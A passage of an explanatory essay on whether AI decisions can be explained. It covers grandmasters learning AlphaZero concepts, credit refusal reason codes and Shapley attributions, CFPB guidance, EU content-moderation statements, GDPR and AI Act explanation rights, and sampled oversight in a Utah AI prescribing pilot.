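In one of these positions, most players would continue attacking the exposed black king with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back and slowly regrouped its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieved the pressure on the king and gave Black time to respond, but it was the only plan that kept White's advantage.

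The grandmasters first tried to solve such positions on their own. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried again with new positions. They found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

This is good evidence that people can learn some ideas that a machine found first, but weaker evidence about how many of those ideas they can learn. Only four players took part, and the study describes no control group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The selection also removed any concept that was too hard to teach to another AI system.

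The grandmasters learned from examples, and Schut and colleagues say the concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them. A person can therefore understand an idea well enough to use it without being able to state it. That may be enough for a chess player or a doctor who works with a model every day, but it would not help a lender that has to put its reasons in a letter.

### Where the argument still holds

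If a large model's success depends on a vast number of unrelated details, the incompressibility argument rules out a complete and exact account of the model that one person can understand. It does not rule out understanding individual decisions. Some decisions may depend on so many factors that any readable explanation omits one that mattered, but the model's size is not enough to identify them.

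Limits on what people can understand are a bigger problem for scientists than for loan applicants, because scientists want general principles. Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), he calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. A physicist could check that such a solution works without learning why it works or where else the same idea applies.

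Krenn does not think this outcome is inevitable. He hopes new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break the solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on the AlphaZero study, wants to teach people at least some of what networks have learned. But science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they could use but not fully explain to their colleagues.

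## Records of institutions that must explain each decision

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. In the European Union, online platforms must give a reason when they remove or restrict a post, and they issue millions of these reasons a day. Because most of the reasons lenders and platforms give are short, standard phrases, they are easy to issue but hard to check.

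### What a refusal letter must contain

Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, puts the American law into practice. According to the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. A lender that approves an application doesn't have to give reasons, and can announce the approval simply by sending the credit card.

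Lenders call the refusal letter an adverse action notice. It must give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. The bureau sets no number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

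This is far less than a full account of the model, but it suits what people can take in. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw eight weights predicted the model's output less accurately than people who saw none.

### From points to reason codes

Lenders fill in the letter using reason codes, each of which stands for a factor and a standard phrase. With a scorecard, a program can pick the codes by subtraction. The bureau describes two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The first uses the average among people whose total score was at or slightly above the passing minimum, and the second uses the average among all applicants.

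Suppose a lender requires 200 points and an applicant scores 130:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of people who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 60 | 20 | 85 | 45 |
| Use of available credit | 25 | 55 | 30 | 60 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 58 | 23 | 60 | 25 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 32 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
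| Total | 130 | 205 | 75 | 245 | 115 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects use of available credit and length of credit history. The second selects payment history and use of available credit. Payment history is therefore the main reason under the second method but missing from the letter under the first, although the applicant and the scorecard are the same.

Neither letter would show the applicant how to get the loan. An applicant who followed the first letter and raised both factors to the average of people who barely passed would gain 53 points, reach 183 and be refused again. A contrastive reason would have to account for at least 70 points. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports a similar criticism from analysts, who argue that these notices rarely give consumers anything they can act on.

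### Models without points

A boosted tree ensemble doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender has to estimate the contributions, often with Shapley values, and choose a comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of group matters. They trained boosted trees on simulated credit records, so they knew every applicant's true risk. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by splitting the gap between the applicant's score and the scores of 50 people who had narrowly passed among the factors.

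They first drew the 50 from everyone who had narrowly passed, then switched to the 50 whose records were most similar to the applicant's according to the model. This change of group altered the main reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model's estimate with the true risk altered it for only about 7%, so the comparison group mattered more than the model's errors.

The table shows one of these applicants, who had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit. The contributions are in log-odds, so each extra unit multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7.

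| Factor | Compared with people who narrowly passed | Compared with the most similar of them |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue accounts | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Credit cards and other revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent credit applications | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The broader group also used 53% of its credit on average, so revolving credit barely distinguishes the applicant from that group. Everyone in the more similar group had an overdue account, but that group used only 27% of its credit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the reversal was unusually large.

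The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet length of credit history is the second reason given when the applicant is compared with the broader group. Sudjianto and Burakov designed the simulation so that a short history lowers the risk of people who use much of their credit. A lender using such a model could truthfully list "length of credit history" without saying whether it was too long or too short, and the applicant would probably conclude that 24 years was too short.

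### Choosing and testing the reasons

Shapley values can also keep the most useful reason out of the letter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example with four factors. A short credit history and heavy use of credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

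Shapley values split the joint effect of 4 units equally between credit history and use of credit. Each gets only 2, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications instead. But correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If someone had misreported the applicant's use of credit, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Congress required the letters partly to help catch such mistakes.

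A lender could instead rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. That would fix the problem in this example but fail in others. If a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the lender would attribute none of the penalty to either factor.

Tests of whether the stated reasons are faithful to the model can give conflicting results. Suppose a model refuses anyone with missed payments or high debt, and an applicant has both, but the refusal letter lists only missed payments. One common test keeps the missed payments and replaces everything else with acceptable values. The model still refuses, so the letter passes. Another test replaces the missed payments and keeps the rest. The model still refuses because of the debt, so the letter fails. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three common tests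 can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

They also worked out the test implicit in a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons. For a letter of a given length, the procedure picks the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to one reference applicant. That test always ranks the procedure's own choice first, so a lender that used it to validate its letters would get a perfect result without learning whether other reasons would have been more useful to applicants.

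Shanklin and colleagues find grounds for narrowing some of the choices. A refusal letter explains why a lender refused an application instead of approving it, so they favour a reference applicant just above the cut-off. The bank's published illustration uses a stronger applicant, at a favourable 75th percentile for every variable. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle how to treat joint effects, where the case for dividing an effect among the variables involved conflicts with the case for pointing applicants to their most consequential problems.

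Agreement between explanation tools doesn't show that they are accurate, because two tools can give the same reasons and both be wrong about the model. FinRegLab (2023), a research organisation, compared tools on the same lending models and evaluated fidelity separately from consistency.

### Whether complexity is an excuse

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. A footnote adds that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

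The CFPB issued a second circular in September 2023 and later printed it in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024). Under this circular, lenders may not tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample checklist if it is inaccurate. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

The bureau also considered lenders that lower a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. The bureau cited a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting credit partly because customers had spent money at places like pawn shops and night clubs.

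The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the bureau's stated reason was a general policy against issuing guidance. The National Consumer Law Center notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau did not dispute the documents' contents. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, an article by the trade group America's Credit Unions, quotes the bureau as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final", though the bureau would not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

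The duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars were statements of policy and created no legal requirements. The bureau amended Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns statements of reasons. A lender that cannot give accurate reasons still risks breaking the law, but the regulator has withdrawn its most explicit warning about complex models.

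The bureau may have restated that warning. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026 with much the same content as the 2022 circular. A single trade column is weak evidence, especially since the bureau had said a year earlier that its policy was not to issue guidance.

From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. An applicant whose credit use had been misreported could then find the error even if the refusal letter didn't mention it. But a list of everything the system used doesn't show which items mattered, and few people would check hundreds of variables.

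### Millions of statements a day

American refusal letters go to applicants privately, so outsiders cannot easily study them in bulk. The European Union's Digital Services Act created a public record of content moderation decisions. When a platform removes a post, limits its visibility or suspends an account, it must normally send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or platform rule that the content broke, and whether the platform used automation. Platforms need not send statements for deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam. Platforms run by all but the smallest companies must also file their statements in a public database, which opened in September 2023.

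In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed the first 100 days, when eight large social media platforms filed 353 million statements, or about 3.5 million a day. That is more than three times the million decisions a day made by the institution in the earlier examples. Volume clearly does not prevent institutions from issuing reasons of this kind.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, studied 156 million statements from two months and found that platforms used automation to detect and decide on most rule-breaking content, but the platform X reported using none. TikTok made over 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X did. Differences this large may reflect how the companies report as well as how they moderate.

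Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the same platforms' transparency reports. They found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and that X had the most inconsistencies. Platforms only partly followed the database's structure, and some of its categories did not fit what they needed to report. So even when every decision has a statement, the statement may be unreliable on a simple fact, such as whether a person or a program made the decision.

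Many of the statements are also uninformative. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that one of the most common grounds was that content fell outside the scope of the platform's service. A user given that reason learns that the platform did not want the post, but not what was wrong with it. Even a more specific category, such as hate speech, identifies the rule but not the words that led a classifier to apply it.

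Researchers can check whether a platform's statements agree with one another and with its reports, but the database does not contain the posts themselves, so they cannot judge whether the stated reason for a removal was true. They also cannot rerun the classifier on an edited version of a post to see whether the decision changes. Although the hundreds of millions of statements are strong evidence that platforms can issue reasons, they give almost no evidence that those reasons are faithful.

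### Explanations on request

European law on automated decisions requires more detail, but only when someone asks for it. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is fully automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough.

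The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not suffice, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

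That suggestion is close to a contrastive reason, and it avoids much of the trouble with lists of factors. An applicant can use it without knowing how the model works, and the company can check it by running the model once more. But it may not reveal every factor that contributed to the refusal.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it needed to protect trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. This allows an expert to examine a model more thoroughly than anyone could from a letter to an applicant.

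Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data protection rule, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so a bank could have to provide an explanation even if a loan officer made the final decision based on a model's score.

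Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify such systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not explicitly postpone Article 86, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, so the delay would make it uncertain whether anyone could use the right before those rules took effect.

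Answering requests is much less work than explaining every decision in detail. If 1% of people asked, an institution that made a million decisions a day would have to prepare 10,000 explanations a day. However, people ask only if they suspect a problem, and a plausible but incomplete reason in the first letter may persuade them that there isn't one.

### Checking a sample

A medical pilot in Utah reduces its checks as volume grows, although they concern the quality of decisions and not explanations. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th. From then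 on, physicians check only a weekly sample.

A physician can judge whether a cream suits a patient without knowing how the system chose it, so the pilot is not evidence that anyone can explain the system's decisions. It does show that regulators may accept checks on a sample when checking everything takes too much work. Sampling can measure a common error fairly well but often misses a rare one. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, a weekly sample of 50 would contain none of them in about three weeks out of five. A lender that audited only a sample of its refusal letters would often miss rare errors too.
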